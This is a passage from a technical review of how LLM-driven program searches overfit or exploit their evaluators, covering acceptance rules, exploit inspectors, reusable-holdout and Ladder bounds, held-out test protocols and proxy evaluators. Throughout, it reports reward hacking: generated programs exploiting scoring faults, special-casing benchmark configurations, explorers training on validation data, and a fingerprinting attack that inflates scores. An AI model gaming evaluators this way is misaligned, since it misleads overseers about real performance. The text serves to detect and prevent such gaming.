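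The formula also lets a false score influence the search after the program that earned it has been discarded. Suppose the best values so far are 80 for both aims and the weights are equal. Harness A scores 78 on functionality and 66 on security, so its penalty is 7. Harness B scores 64 and 70, so its penalty is 8, and the search ranks A higher. An exploit then scores 100 on security. The penalties become 17 for A and 15 for B, so the search now ranks B higher, although B is 14 points worse on functionality and only 4 points better on security. Discarding the exploit would not reverse this unless the search also reset its record of the best security score.

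Yu and colleagues compared several acceptance rules while keeping the other main parts of their system the same. The table shows the percentage of search tasks on which the evolved harness succeeded.

| Acceptance rule | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted sum of the two scores | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| One aim at a time, in turn | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
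| Fixed minimum for security | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Harmony Harness leads the next-best rules by 6.7 points on the joint measure, or two tasks in 30. More importantly, these scores come from the tasks that guided the search, and Yu and colleagues say such scores cannot establish that a harness is secure. Harmony Harness kept 55% of its security gain on the unfamiliar tasks, but that test compared complete systems, which also differ in how they edit and run a harness, so it doesn't show how much the acceptance rule contributed.

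### Keeping suspected exploits out of the parent pool

Another approach is to inspect each program before the search can use it as a parent. In Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads every candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent decides that the candidate exploits the scoring, the search can't build on it. Vesper also keeps rejected candidates out of the database that later agents consult for ideas, so those agents should not find them there as examples.

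Ishibashi and colleagues argue that inspection is necessary because one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. Their task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and they found that more capable models produced exploits more often.

An inspector's mistakes can accumulate in the archive. Suppose 1% of candidates contain a new exploit and the inspector misses one in ten of those. About one new exploit will then get past the inspector in every 1,000 candidates. Its children will contain much the same code, and an inspector that approved the parent will probably approve them too. The inspector's error rate on new exploits is therefore a poor guide to how many copies the archive will eventually hold.

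What the inspector reads also affects which overfitted rules it can catch. Yu and colleagues use a language model to estimate the risk that a change overfits, and reject the change if the risk is too high. They show the model only the difference between parent and child and the stated reason for the change. They withhold the records of failed tasks because almost any edit looks reasonable as a response to a particular failure. But if an overfitted rule passes this check once, it will not appear in the difference between that harness and its children. An inspector that reads the whole program, as Vesper's does, has another chance to notice it.

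### Reasons to keep an incumbent

Retention also spreads real improvements, as it did in most of Farmer's control searches and in AIRA2 with hidden evaluation. Replacing good programs too readily can harm a search. Flageat and Cully say Deep-Grid has difficulty converging on the best controllers because any newcomer can replace any stored one. On Ant, it did worse than the methods that re-test their archives, though the two researchers also suggest that its approach copes poorly with very large controllers. Cozzuto's 2026 thesis on vehicle routing credits keeping the incumbent with preventing a collapse in feasibility, the share of solutions that obey the problem's rules.

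That result is compatible with the harm from lucky incumbents. A checker can determine exactly whether a route exceeds a vehicle's capacity, so a program that passed on a set of routes will pass on them again. Its stored record is reliable, and keeping the program gives the search a valid solution to return to. A single noisy measurement of speed or accuracy is a much weaker reason to keep a program. A search could therefore keep its last valid program while re-testing the score that ranks it first.

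### Separating retention from selection

Selection alone can pick a false winner, as one of Smith's two pools shows. Retention can make this worse by blocking better programs, repeatedly sampling close relatives of a lucky program, and letting small false gains build up over many rounds. Only some of these effects have direct experimental support. The comparison between ordinary and random MAP-Elites supports the effect of repeatedly sampling close relatives, but for robot controllers. Smith's searches reached scores that no independent program did, which is consistent with small false gains building up, but most of these searches also gave the model feedback that the independent runs lacked.

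A direct test would change only the retention rule, keep the model, prompts, evaluator and budget the same, and compare the winners' held-out scores. Flageat and Cully did something close to this for controllers by re-measuring whole archives, though in the same simulators. Smith compared prompts and complete search systems, and Yu and colleagues isolated the acceptance rule, but only on search tasks.

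In their AIRA2 study, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran evolution with hidden and with self-reported scores, but ran independent attempts only with hidden ones. If retention amplifies false scores, evolution's lead over independent attempts should shrink or reverse when agents report their own scores. Testing this would require independent attempts with self-reported scores too. Brilliantov and colleagues' results with self-reported scores can't fill this gap because their models and search methods were different.

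## How far a reused evaluator can be trusted

Most searches score every program on the same instances. This makes comparisons between programs fairer, but each score also gives the search information about those instances. Later programs can come to depend on the instances even if the model is never shown them. This is *adaptive reuse*, and statisticians have worked out how much it can inflate a score.

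### Why later programs are no longer independent

Suppose someone writes 1,000 programs before seeing any scores, then runs them all on 1,000 randomly drawn instances, with scores between 0 and 1. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. For one program and N instances, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²N). A *union bound* adds up this probability over all the programs, which here gives 95% confidence that every program's average score is within 0.073 of its expected value, compared with 0.043 for a single program. Testing many programs therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

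That calculation requires programs that were fixed before the instances were drawn. In program search, only the starting program and the model's first attempt qualify. Each later program depends on earlier scores, which depend on the instances.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much difference this can make. In its example competition, entrants submit lists of yes/no predictions and see the share they got right. An entrant who knows nothing about the data submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each item. Every kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

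Suppose 400 lists of random yes-or-no answers are scored on 4,000 items, and the lists that score above half are combined by majority vote. A normal approximation puts the vote at about 57% correct on those items. Picking the best single list would give just over 52%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. On any other items, the vote is still right only half the time. Blum and Hardt ran this attack with 4,000 scored labels and 8,000 others, and found the same pattern. Program search also recombines high-scoring parents, though much less systematically.

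### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to reveal less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a *reusable holdout*, which places an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and a second set of instances. In program search, it would work as follows:

1. Thresholdout computes the program's average score on the training instances, which the search may inspect freely, and on the holdout instances, which it may not.
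2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, Thresholdout returns the training score. The search learns only that the program did not overfit noticeably.
3. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout score with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold. The noise is large enough that replacing any one holdout instance would barely change the probability of any reply. This property, called differential privacy, means that the replies can't reveal much about particular instances. The number of programs Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the number of holdout instances, provided that the number of overfitted programs grows no faster than the square of the number of holdout instances.

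Under the paper's noise setting and sample-size condition, the proven guarantee requires more than 200,000 holdout instances for 1,000 programs, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. This is a worst-case requirement, so a smaller holdout may work in practice.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that accepts a wider class of hypotheses. It suggests forming hypotheses with adaptive methods on one set of data, then confirming them on a protected holdout before publication.

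### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, needs only one set of instances. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a margin η, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it returns the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 70%. The evaluator returns 70% for a program that scores 71% and for one that scores 40%, but it returns 74% for one that scores 74.3%. The random-list attack gains little here because most lists produce no new information.

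The published score can rise only about 1/η times, or 50 times with a 2-point margin, so a short list of when it rose and to what value gives the complete history of replies. Few such histories are possible, so the search could have reached few programs, and a union bound covers them all. For T submissions and n instances, the worst-case error is of order (log(Tn)/n)^(1/3). Under the random-list attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error is of order √(T/n). Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions on 4,000 instances raises the first expression by about 13% and multiplies the second by ten.

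*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses randomness to improve the error bound from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of instances. Halving the bound then takes about 5.7 times as many instances instead of 8. The guarantee also weakens when one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of instances needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to parallel searches that share an evaluator and later pool their programs.

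A fixed margin can hide real progress. If a search improves by 1 point at a time, a Ladder with a 2-point margin shows no improvement until the gains add up. Blum and Hardt's parameter-free version therefore computes the margin from the data, as the standard deviation of the per-instance differences between the new submission and the best one, divided by the square root of the number of instances. If two classifiers differ in correctness on 4% of 4,000 instances, the margin is about 0.3 points.

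They replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through this version, and the rankings barely changed, though little overfitting had occurred in the original competition anyway. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. A search with a single incumbent is similar, but it usually accepts any improvement in score, however small, and shows the model every score in full.

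### An upper bound from counting programs

Gallego applies the same reasoning directly to program search. Let N be the number of instances, drawn independently from one distribution, and B the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on an instance. Let k be the total number of bits of feedback that the search receives, and β the probability that the guarantee fails. A program's true score is its average over the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a true score more than r below its search score, where

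r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix all the model's random choices in advance. The first program is then fixed too, and the second depends only on the reply to the first. With one-bit replies, there are two possible second programs, four possible third programs, and so on. Including the starting program, the search could reach at most 2^(k+1) programs.
2. Every program in this tree was fixed before the instances were drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The probability that its search score exceeds its true score by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).
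3. A union bound multiplies this probability by 2^(k+1). Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

The guarantee covers every path through the tree, not just the one the search takes, so it holds for any model and any prompt, whether or not anyone intends to game the evaluator.

If a search runs for ten rounds and its only feedback is whether each new program beat the incumbent, then with three instances, as in Gallego's GPU experiments, and β = 0.05, r is about 1.33B. This margin is wider than the whole range of scores, so it gives no guarantee. The next table shows how many instances would reduce r to 0.1B. Gallego calculated the first and fourth rows, and the others follow from the same formula.

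| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Total bits, k | Instances needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse than the incumbent | 10 | about 530 |
| One score, rounded to 100 levels | 66 | about 2,500 |
| One 64-bit score | 640 | about 22,000 |
| Three 64-bit scores | 1,920 | about 67,000 |
| A 64-bit score for every instance | 640N | no number is enough |

The 67,000 figure assumes that the search still receives only three scores per round, such as averages over three groups of instances. If it receives a separate score for every instance, k grows as fast as N and r stays at about 14.9B. Such a search won't necessarily overfit, because the proof has to allow for a search that uses every digit of a 64-bit score, and most of those digits are of no use to the model.

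Longer searches need more instances even with minimal feedback. A thousand one-bit rounds would require about 35,000 for the same margin.

### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

Gallego also proves that no general guarantee can be tighter by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that programs can recognise which of m equally likely groups an instance belongs to and raise or lower their score by σ on each group. Fingerprinting makes this possible.

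The attack works on pairs of groups. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on one group and equally badly on the other. Comparing this program with a neutral one reveals which group has more instances in the evaluator. After m/2 comparisons, the attacker writes a final program that does well on the more common group in every pair and badly on the other. Its true score is no better than the neutral program's, because all the groups are equally common in the distribution. Its search score is higher, on average by at least

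(σ/8) √(m/N),

provided that m is even and no more than N/4. The attack uses k = m/2 bits, so the inflation grows with √(k/N), as in the upper bound.

For example, 48 instances might fall into 12 groups. If one pair of groups has five and three instances, the final program gains σ on each of the five and loses σ on each of the three, which adds 2σ/48 to its average. With σ at its maximum of B/2, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale after six comparisons. Gallego's simulation gives 14 points. The upper bound for the same case is about 29 points, so it does not greatly overstate what a determined attacker could gain.

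The theorem shows that inflation of this order is possible with very little feedback, but not that a given search will reach it, so Gallego goes too far in describing the theory as a proof that gaming is "inevitable". The attacker in the theorem follows a fixed plan whose only purpose is to learn about the sample. A language model trying to write a faster program may find real improvements first, and the theorem doesn't give the rate at which it would find the attack by chance. The theorem also doesn't cover an evaluator with three fixed instances, because N is then too small for the condition on m. A program can recognise all three instances, and only the range of possible scores limits the inflation.

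Recognition becomes harder when instances come from a very large set. Gallego shows that if a program can name at most L specific instances, and no instance has a probability above p, its score is inflated by at most 2σL√(p/N) on average. A program with a hundred special cases therefore gains little if there are a billion equally likely instances. The bound doesn't cover programs that recognise ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that divided them into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one that named single values.

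### Winning strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Despite these worst cases, machine learning researchers have reused test sets heavily for decades with surprisingly little harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks in 2019. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over.

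Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the result is often a familiar model with a few well-chosen settings. If a short message is enough to recreate that model, the recreated model can depend on the validation data only through the message. The union bound can then be taken over possible messages instead of reachable programs.

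They tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An explorer agent ran up to several hundred experiments, receiving only an overall validation score after each. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then got this message and the training data, but no validation data, code or record of the search. One 64-token message named a pretrained language model and gave its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings.

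The explorers reached 41 new best scores. The fresh agents beat or came within 5% of 38 of them, and the three failures were on two image tasks. Agents that received an empty message did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the messages conveyed useful information.

The formal guarantee for the recreated models is much weaker than these results suggest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula gives a 95% margin of about 20 percentage points for a 32-token message. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, since it counts every possible string of tokens while the agents use a small set of technical terms. The guarantee also covers only the recreated model, not the explorer's original.

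### One-bit feedback in practice

In another experiment, the explorer was told only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well on separate held-out data as it did with numerical scores, or slightly better. One-bit feedback also gives a much smaller k, which helps when a guarantee is needed.

Bertran and colleagues also count the possible histories more carefully than Gallego does. A history with j improvements in T rounds is fully described by when those improvements occurred. The first program always counts as an improvement, so there are at most C(T − 1, j − 1) such histories, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Bertran and colleagues stopped each run after 50 rounds or seven improvements. On the five classification tasks, their 95% intervals had half-widths of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and the actual gaps between validation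 and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

For a longer search of a thousand rounds with at most 20 improvements, the same count would reduce the number of instances needed for a margin of 0.1B from about 35,000 to about 4,900. The guarantee holds only if the limits on rounds and improvements are set before the search begins.

### Compression and programs with special cases

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the argument fail. They told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means, let them read individual validation examples, and made some validation sets smaller or noisier. The explorers began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their held-out result. Fresh agents given 128-token messages failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

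This shows that compression can detect blatant overfitting but is less informative about mild cases. A fresh agent passed if it came within 5% of the explorer's score. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy, the fresh agent could fall short by 4.7 points and still pass, so a false gain of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed.

The experiments also covered only trained models, not programs that branch on recognisable instances, and such a program could easily pass the compression test. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 32-token message carries at most about 530 bits, far too few to list the answers to 5,000 yes/no questions but enough for the instruction "use a fast path when the degree is 2". A fresh agent could follow that instruction and reproduce both the high search score and the poor performance elsewhere.

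This is consistent with the theory, in which a short description limits overfitting only if there are many more instances than the description could exploit. With three instances, even a ten-bit description gives a useless margin of 1.33B. The evidence from Bertran and colleagues is therefore most relevant to searches with thousands of hidden validation examples. It fits the AIRA2 experiment, in which three days of search on hidden labels produced little overfitting, but it is weak evidence that a benchmark with three known configurations can be trusted.

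Both analyses also assume that information about the instances can reach the program only through feedback. But a language model may have learned a public test set during training, and a few words could then be enough to make it use that knowledge. Bertran and colleagues prohibited pretrained models on ImageNet for a similar reason, but they accept that their experiments don't fully rule out memorisation by the agents themselves.

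### Guarantees about the wrong distribution

All these guarantees relate a score on the chosen instances to the average over the distribution that produced them. That average predicts performance in use only if the instances come from the same distribution as the real workload and the evaluator scores them correctly. A million Weibull packing instances would give a precise estimate of how a rule performs on more Weibull instances, but not on items whose sizes follow a different distribution.

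The theory also doesn't cover errors in the simulator. Suppose a search for a walking controller uses a million simulated episodes and receives 1,920 bits of feedback. Gallego's formula gives a margin of about 0.026B, so the winner's search score is very close to its average in that simulator. If the simulator wrongly adds energy whenever a leg twitches, the guarantee still holds for a controller that exploits the error and makes a real robot fall over.

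## What a held-out evaluation must contain to detect the failure

A thorough evaluation needs several held-out tests, because no single test detects all three problems: noise, instance overfitting and evaluator exploits. Each test in this table changes something that the tests above it keep fixed.

| Test | What changes | Failure it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Random noise only | A lucky score | A program that fits the scored instances |
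| Fresh instances | New draws from the same distribution | Instance overfitting | A program that works only on that distribution |
| Shifted conditions | Distribution, size or physical parameters | Dependence on the range used in the search | Most evaluator exploits |
| Second evaluator | The code that produces the score | Most evaluator exploits | A fault that both evaluators have |
| Real deployment | Everything | Any mismatch between the evaluators and actual use | A failure too rare for the trial to show |

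A program can pass any of these tests and fail the next. The cache policy that kept every token, for example, did just as well on additional questions. The tests are listed roughly from least to most effort, so it makes sense to start with repeat runs and stop if the gain disappears.

### Repeat runs

One rerun is a weak check. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged training code, that about one in seven useless changes would pass a check with one random seed.

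*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a gate to prevent "champion pollution", the promotion of programs that were merely lucky. The system estimates σ, the standard deviation of the score over runs of the same code. A candidate that beats the best program by more than 2σ replaces it immediately, while one that wins by less must win again with a new seed.

This gate only roughly halves the rate of false replacements. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the best program, whose stored score is accurate. The candidate has a 2.3% chance of scoring higher by more than 2σ and a 47.7% chance of scoring higher by less, and the second run confirms half of those smaller wins. It therefore replaces the best program 26% of the time, compared with 50% without the gate.

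*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its system first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It credits an improvement only if the gain exceeds that noise by a set margin and the program obeys the task's constraints on every seed.

### Fresh instances and shifted conditions

Fresh instances should exclude any the researchers have already looked at. Farmer's held-out seeds, for instance, did not overlap with another 100 he had inspected in a pilot study.

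A held-out evaluation must change the conditions in ways that the program is claimed to handle. *AgentServeSim* (2026) evolves policies for servers that run language-model agents, and describes them as specific to one workload and hardware configuration. One policy cut the average job completion time by 2.8% on the target workload and by 2.3% at another request rate. Failure on different hardware would not contradict the paper's claim, but it would matter for a policy offered as a general replacement.

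Random shifts measure average performance under new conditions. Finding the worst conditions takes a directed search. Zhou and colleagues built one for systems code, and Liu and colleagues built one into RAISE for packing rules.

Many programs pass held-out tests. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents revised robot-control code over several rounds and chose among the revisions using only training tasks. The improvement carried over to blind tests. On another benchmark, test success fell when the researchers removed the regression check, which guards against revisions that break something that used to work.

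### A second evaluator

A second evaluator is most useful if someone writes it from the task description without reusing the first evaluator's code. It should also compute the result from the program's output and ignore anything the program reports about itself.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports a fault in each of four systems evaluators. Programs could pass by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, dropping part of a dataset, misstating their own price or answering only 2% of requests. In Prism, one of the four, the best program failed a direct check of coverage in 22 of 120 searches. Only the Prism fault was visible in the logs, and the researchers had to rerun the programs to catch the other three.

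For a controller, the second evaluator is another simulator. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) trains a policy in a fast simulator, freezes it, and tests it in a more realistic one with different dynamics. The inputs and available decisions stay the same, so a change of interface can't explain a drop in performance. The same setup would work for an evolved program.

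The main obstacle to testing on a second, independent simulator is cost. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes robotics teams that settle on one "validation sim" and then find it too expensive to support another. Such a team can still halve the time step, change the integration method or check that energy is conserved. These checks cover only the faults that somebody thought of, whereas an independent simulator can reveal others.

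When an evolved program scores differently in two simulators, either simulator could be wrong. Running the baseline program in both helps to identify which. If the baseline scores about the same in both while the evolved program does much worse in the second, the evolved program is probably exploiting the first simulator.

### Real deployment

According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), most results for agents that write robot code come from simulation, with no matching real trials. The survey also describes simulators whose results correlate well with real ones, including a video-based simulator that reached a correlation of 0.86 across types of test condition but underestimated how often the robots succeeded. Such a simulator may rank programs correctly but misestimate the size of an improvement.

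These correlations probably overstate how accurately a simulator would evaluate an evolved program. A simulator can rank ordinary controllers accurately but still give a misleading score to a program that a search selected for its score in that simulator.

Real trials are expensive, but simulation can make each one more informative. Suppose researchers run a program from n real starting positions and from the same positions in simulation. Let σ² be the variance of the real scores and ρ the correlation between the paired scores. With unlimited extra simulated runs, the best linear correction gives an estimate of real performance with variance

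(1 − ρ²) σ² / n.

When the correlation ρ between simulated and real results is 0.9, combining 20 real trials with simulation gives as much information as about 105 real trials alone, but only as much as 22 when ρ is 0.3. To raise the correlation, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same random seed in both settings and averages 20 simulated runs from start positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real one.

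### The protocol in order

1. Before the search, write down the held-out conditions, the baseline program, the measure of success and the number of instances.
2. Keep the held-out conditions out of the prompts, the feedback and any file the model can read.
3. When the search ends, choose the final program by its search score and freeze it.
4. Score the final program and the baseline program once on the same held-out instances.
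5. Count every later look at those instances as reuse.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) is a good example of the first step. Before any run, the study's plan file fixed the task, the budget and the rule for generating random seeds. The experiment's log recorded a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and the software would not continue a study whose plan had changed.

Held-out conditions must also be separate from the search conditions. Cheng and colleagues recommend separate validation sets, but they didn't use one to report results for their scheduler of cheap cloud machines. They sampled 30% of the workload traces for the search and reported a 6% average improvement in savings on the full set, which included that 30%. A gain of 13% on the search traces and 3% on the others would produce the same average. They don't report the two parts separately, so readers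 can't tell how much of the gain transferred.

Researchers can easily reuse held-out data without noticing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers ran a small search, checked the held-out results, worked out why these lagged behind the search scores, and ran a larger search. This is a sensible way to repair an evaluator, but the held-out data then influences the next search, so the final result must be tested on data that no one has used.

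The chance of a false success grows with the number of times the held-out evaluation is used. If a program is no better than the baseline, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing it to be better. With ten such programs and independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is 22%. The bounds on adaptive reuse cover the harder case, in which each result also influences the next program.

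After the search, researchers can score earlier winners on held-out instances to find out when a fault appeared. Gallego did this for three GPU programs and found that their held-out performance dropped when the best program so far gained special code for the benchmark's settings. But if researchers then pick the version with the best held-out score, the held-out instances have become part of the selection.

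### Conditions the model can't guess

A hidden condition is a weak test if it comes from a short public list. Cryptographic standards, for example, use only a few moduli. A model that has learned them can write a branch for each one, and the held-out test then measures its knowledge of the standards. GPT-5.5 probably relied on such knowledge when it wrote special code for an undisclosed but standard hash width.

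Problem sizes can take many more values, so a few special cases are unlikely to cover a size chosen at random. Gallego recommends sizes that people don't normally use. His held-out grids, with sides of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two, exposed kernels that had fast code for sides of 256, 1,024 and 2,048.

Testing on unusual sizes doesn't catch a program that relies on a range of sizes or on the statistics of the data. So Gallego also recommends changing the data distribution, running the same code in a heavier context, and testing arithmetic that the search never ran.

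If users need only the items on a short list, the evaluation should score all of them. The evaluation is weak when it uses one item from the list to represent an unlimited set of conditions.

Two of Gallego's other rules concern simple safeguards. Prompt instructions are not enough, since a program can satisfy their wording and still specialise. A text search for branches that test configuration values is a useful first filter, but it would have missed the carry-less multiplication kernel.

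The held-out test also has to measure performance. All nine kernels that Gallego classified as tuned to the scored configurations would have passed a correctness test, but eight of them ran slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration.

### How many instances to use

Suppose both programs run on the same N instances, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s from one instance to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of d at the 5% level, the test needs

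N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If s is 10 points and d is 1 point, N is 7.84 × 100, or about 784 instances. With five instances, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × 10 / √5, or about 12.5 points. If the researchers also have to estimate s from those five instances, the smallest detectable difference is closer to 17 points.

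Testing both programs on the same instances greatly reduces the number of instances needed. Suppose each program's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between the two programs' scores is 0.875. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a test that would need about 6,270 separate instances for each program needs only about 780 shared ones.

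Two programs tested with the same random seed can still get different instances, because if one draws an extra random number, everything generated afterwards can change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a comparison in which a fallback version of the code changed the randomisation in this way. The agent corrected it by restoring a separate seed for each problem. Generating all the instances in advance also works.

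As in the scaffold experiment, new instances are more useful than repeat runs of old ones. Suppose that, of the variance of 100 in the example, 64 comes from real differences between instances and 36 from noise within each instance. With one run per instance, the test needs 784 instances, and therefore 784 runs of each program. Ten runs per instance would reduce the variance to 67.6 and the number of instances to 530, but would require 5,300 runs of each program.

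An average can also hide rare disasters. If a controller doesn't crash in 784 episodes, its true crash rate could still be nearly 0.4% (at 95% confidence). That rate may be acceptable in a game but not in an aircraft.

### Google's guidance and fixed seeds

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its guide to AlphaEvolve, recommends fixed random seeds and held-out validation of the winning programs. It also advises users to run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, to check for suspiciously short running times, to confirm that protected code has not changed, and to hide the scoring code from the model.

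Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but they also let the search overfit to those seeds, as Farmer's Acrobot results suggest. Rerunning a program on the same seed would not reveal this overfitting.

A compromise is to score every program in a generation on the same seeds, then change the seeds for the next generation and re-score the stored programs on them. With an archive of 10 programs and 50 new programs per generation, re-scoring adds 20% to the number of evaluations. A program can still fit the general range of conditions, so the held-out test is still necessary.

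Hiding the scoring code makes a deliberate exploit harder to write but doesn't prevent accidental ones.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, and suggests turning even hard limits into gradual penalties because these help guide the search. But Google's page on reward hacking warns that a search may produce programs that break a constraint if the penalty is too small. Both pieces of advice can work if partial credit applies only during the search and the final test rejects any program that breaks a hard limit.

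The amount of feedback needs a similar compromise. When Cheng and colleagues evolved the cloud scheduler, it cut costs by 7.7% if the feedback gave only the average cost, 13.0% if it also included the five worst cases, and 10.2% if it included every trace in detail. They attribute the smaller saving with every trace to overfitting. Longer prompts might also explain it, since too much detail can make a model perform worse.

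### Janus and evaluators that evolve

In some tasks, even one real evaluation is slow. Putting a physical battery cell through 100 charging cycles takes about four days, for example. A faster substitute, or proxy, can score most candidates instead, but a search can exploit it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Janus* with a fluorescent protein. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, then let it guide a wider search. The proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

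Janus evolves the proxies along with the programs:

1. A language model writes new programs based on parents that have passed real evaluation.
2. Several proxies score each new program. A language model wrote the proxies too, as short programs whose equations and thresholds Janus fits to the real results so far.
3. Janus ranks the waiting programs by predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty, and sends the highest-ranked one for real evaluation. From time to time it sends an unranked program, in case all the proxies have misjudged a good idea.
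4. Only a program that passes real evaluation can become a parent or the incumbent.
5. Janus refits the proxies to the new results, evolves new ones, and gives less weight to any that recommended a failure.

The baseline was a search that evolved only the programs, using the same budget of real evaluations. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

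| Task | "Real" evaluator | Programs only | Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | Model of a battery, 30 cycles at each of three temperatures | 82 | 32 |
| Network queues | Six 8-second simulations with fixed seeds | 222 | 100 |
| Splitting light by wavelength | Two-dimensional optical simulation | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor | Equations for three operating scenarios | 15 | 3 |
| Perishable stock | 36 fixed episodes of 180 days | 29 | 5 |

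The average saving was 59.1%, and Janus also finished with better programs on all five tasks. It used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation, which is a minor drawback if the evaluation takes days. Each method had only three runs per task, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Evolving the proxies seems to contribute to the result. Without it, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on network queues and from 656% to 430% on the optical task. On three tasks, the evolved proxies also ranked 40 later programs more accurately than the original proxies did.

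The evolved proxies can still be wrong, and a search can exploit their errors until new real results correct them. Real validation limits the damage, because a program that gets falsely high scores from every proxy wastes a real evaluation, but those scores can't make it a parent.

The "real" evaluators are a bigger concern because all five are simulators. The battery evaluator, for instance, simulates 30 cycles and then predicts the cell's lifetime with a formula. A charging program could exploit an error in that formula and still pass every check in Janus. The network and stock evaluators also reuse fixed seeds or episodes, so programs can overfit to them.

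Liu and colleagues report no separate held-out score for the final programs. Their results show that Janus finds high-scoring programs with fewer calls to an expensive evaluator, but they don't show that those programs work on physical batteries or live networks. Researchers could easily add final tests in a second simulator and on real equipment after a Janus search, and the budget saved on evaluations could help fund them.

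### What to report

A reader needs six items to judge whether a gain transfers:

- the search gain and the held-out gain over the same baseline program
- the number of programs scored, including those from abandoned searches
- the retention rule, and whether the search re-scored stored programs
- the number of looks at each held-out test
- an interval for every held-out gain
- a cause for each failure, with the code or measurement that supports it

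Gallego recommends the last item because a failure rate alone does not distinguish gaming from harmless cases. Researchers should also note when the evidence fits more than one cause.

### A crane controller from start to finish

Suppose a team wants a program that moves a warehouse crane quickly without leaving its load swinging. The score runs from 0 to 100. The baseline is the hand-written controller already in use, and the simulator covers loads of up to 2 tonnes.

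Before the search, the team runs a pilot and finds that paired differences between two controllers have a standard deviation of about 10 points. A 1-point gain would be useful, so the team plans to test on 784 new starting conditions and another 784 with loads of 2 to 3 tonnes. A colleague writes a second simulator from the crane's drawings. The team also reserves 40 pairs of real lifts, enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points.

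The search scores 600 programs once each on 20 starting conditions and keeps the best ten. The winner beats the baseline by 12.0 points. The table shows how this gain holds up, along with the results of a second search.

| Test | First winner's gain (95% interval) | Second winner's gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Search score | +12.0 | +7.0 |
| Repeat runs, same 20 starts | +9.5 | +6.1 |
| 784 new starts | +8.0 (7.3 to 8.7) | +5.2 (4.5 to 5.9) |
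| 784 starts with heavier loads | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.0) | +4.1 (3.4 to 4.8) |
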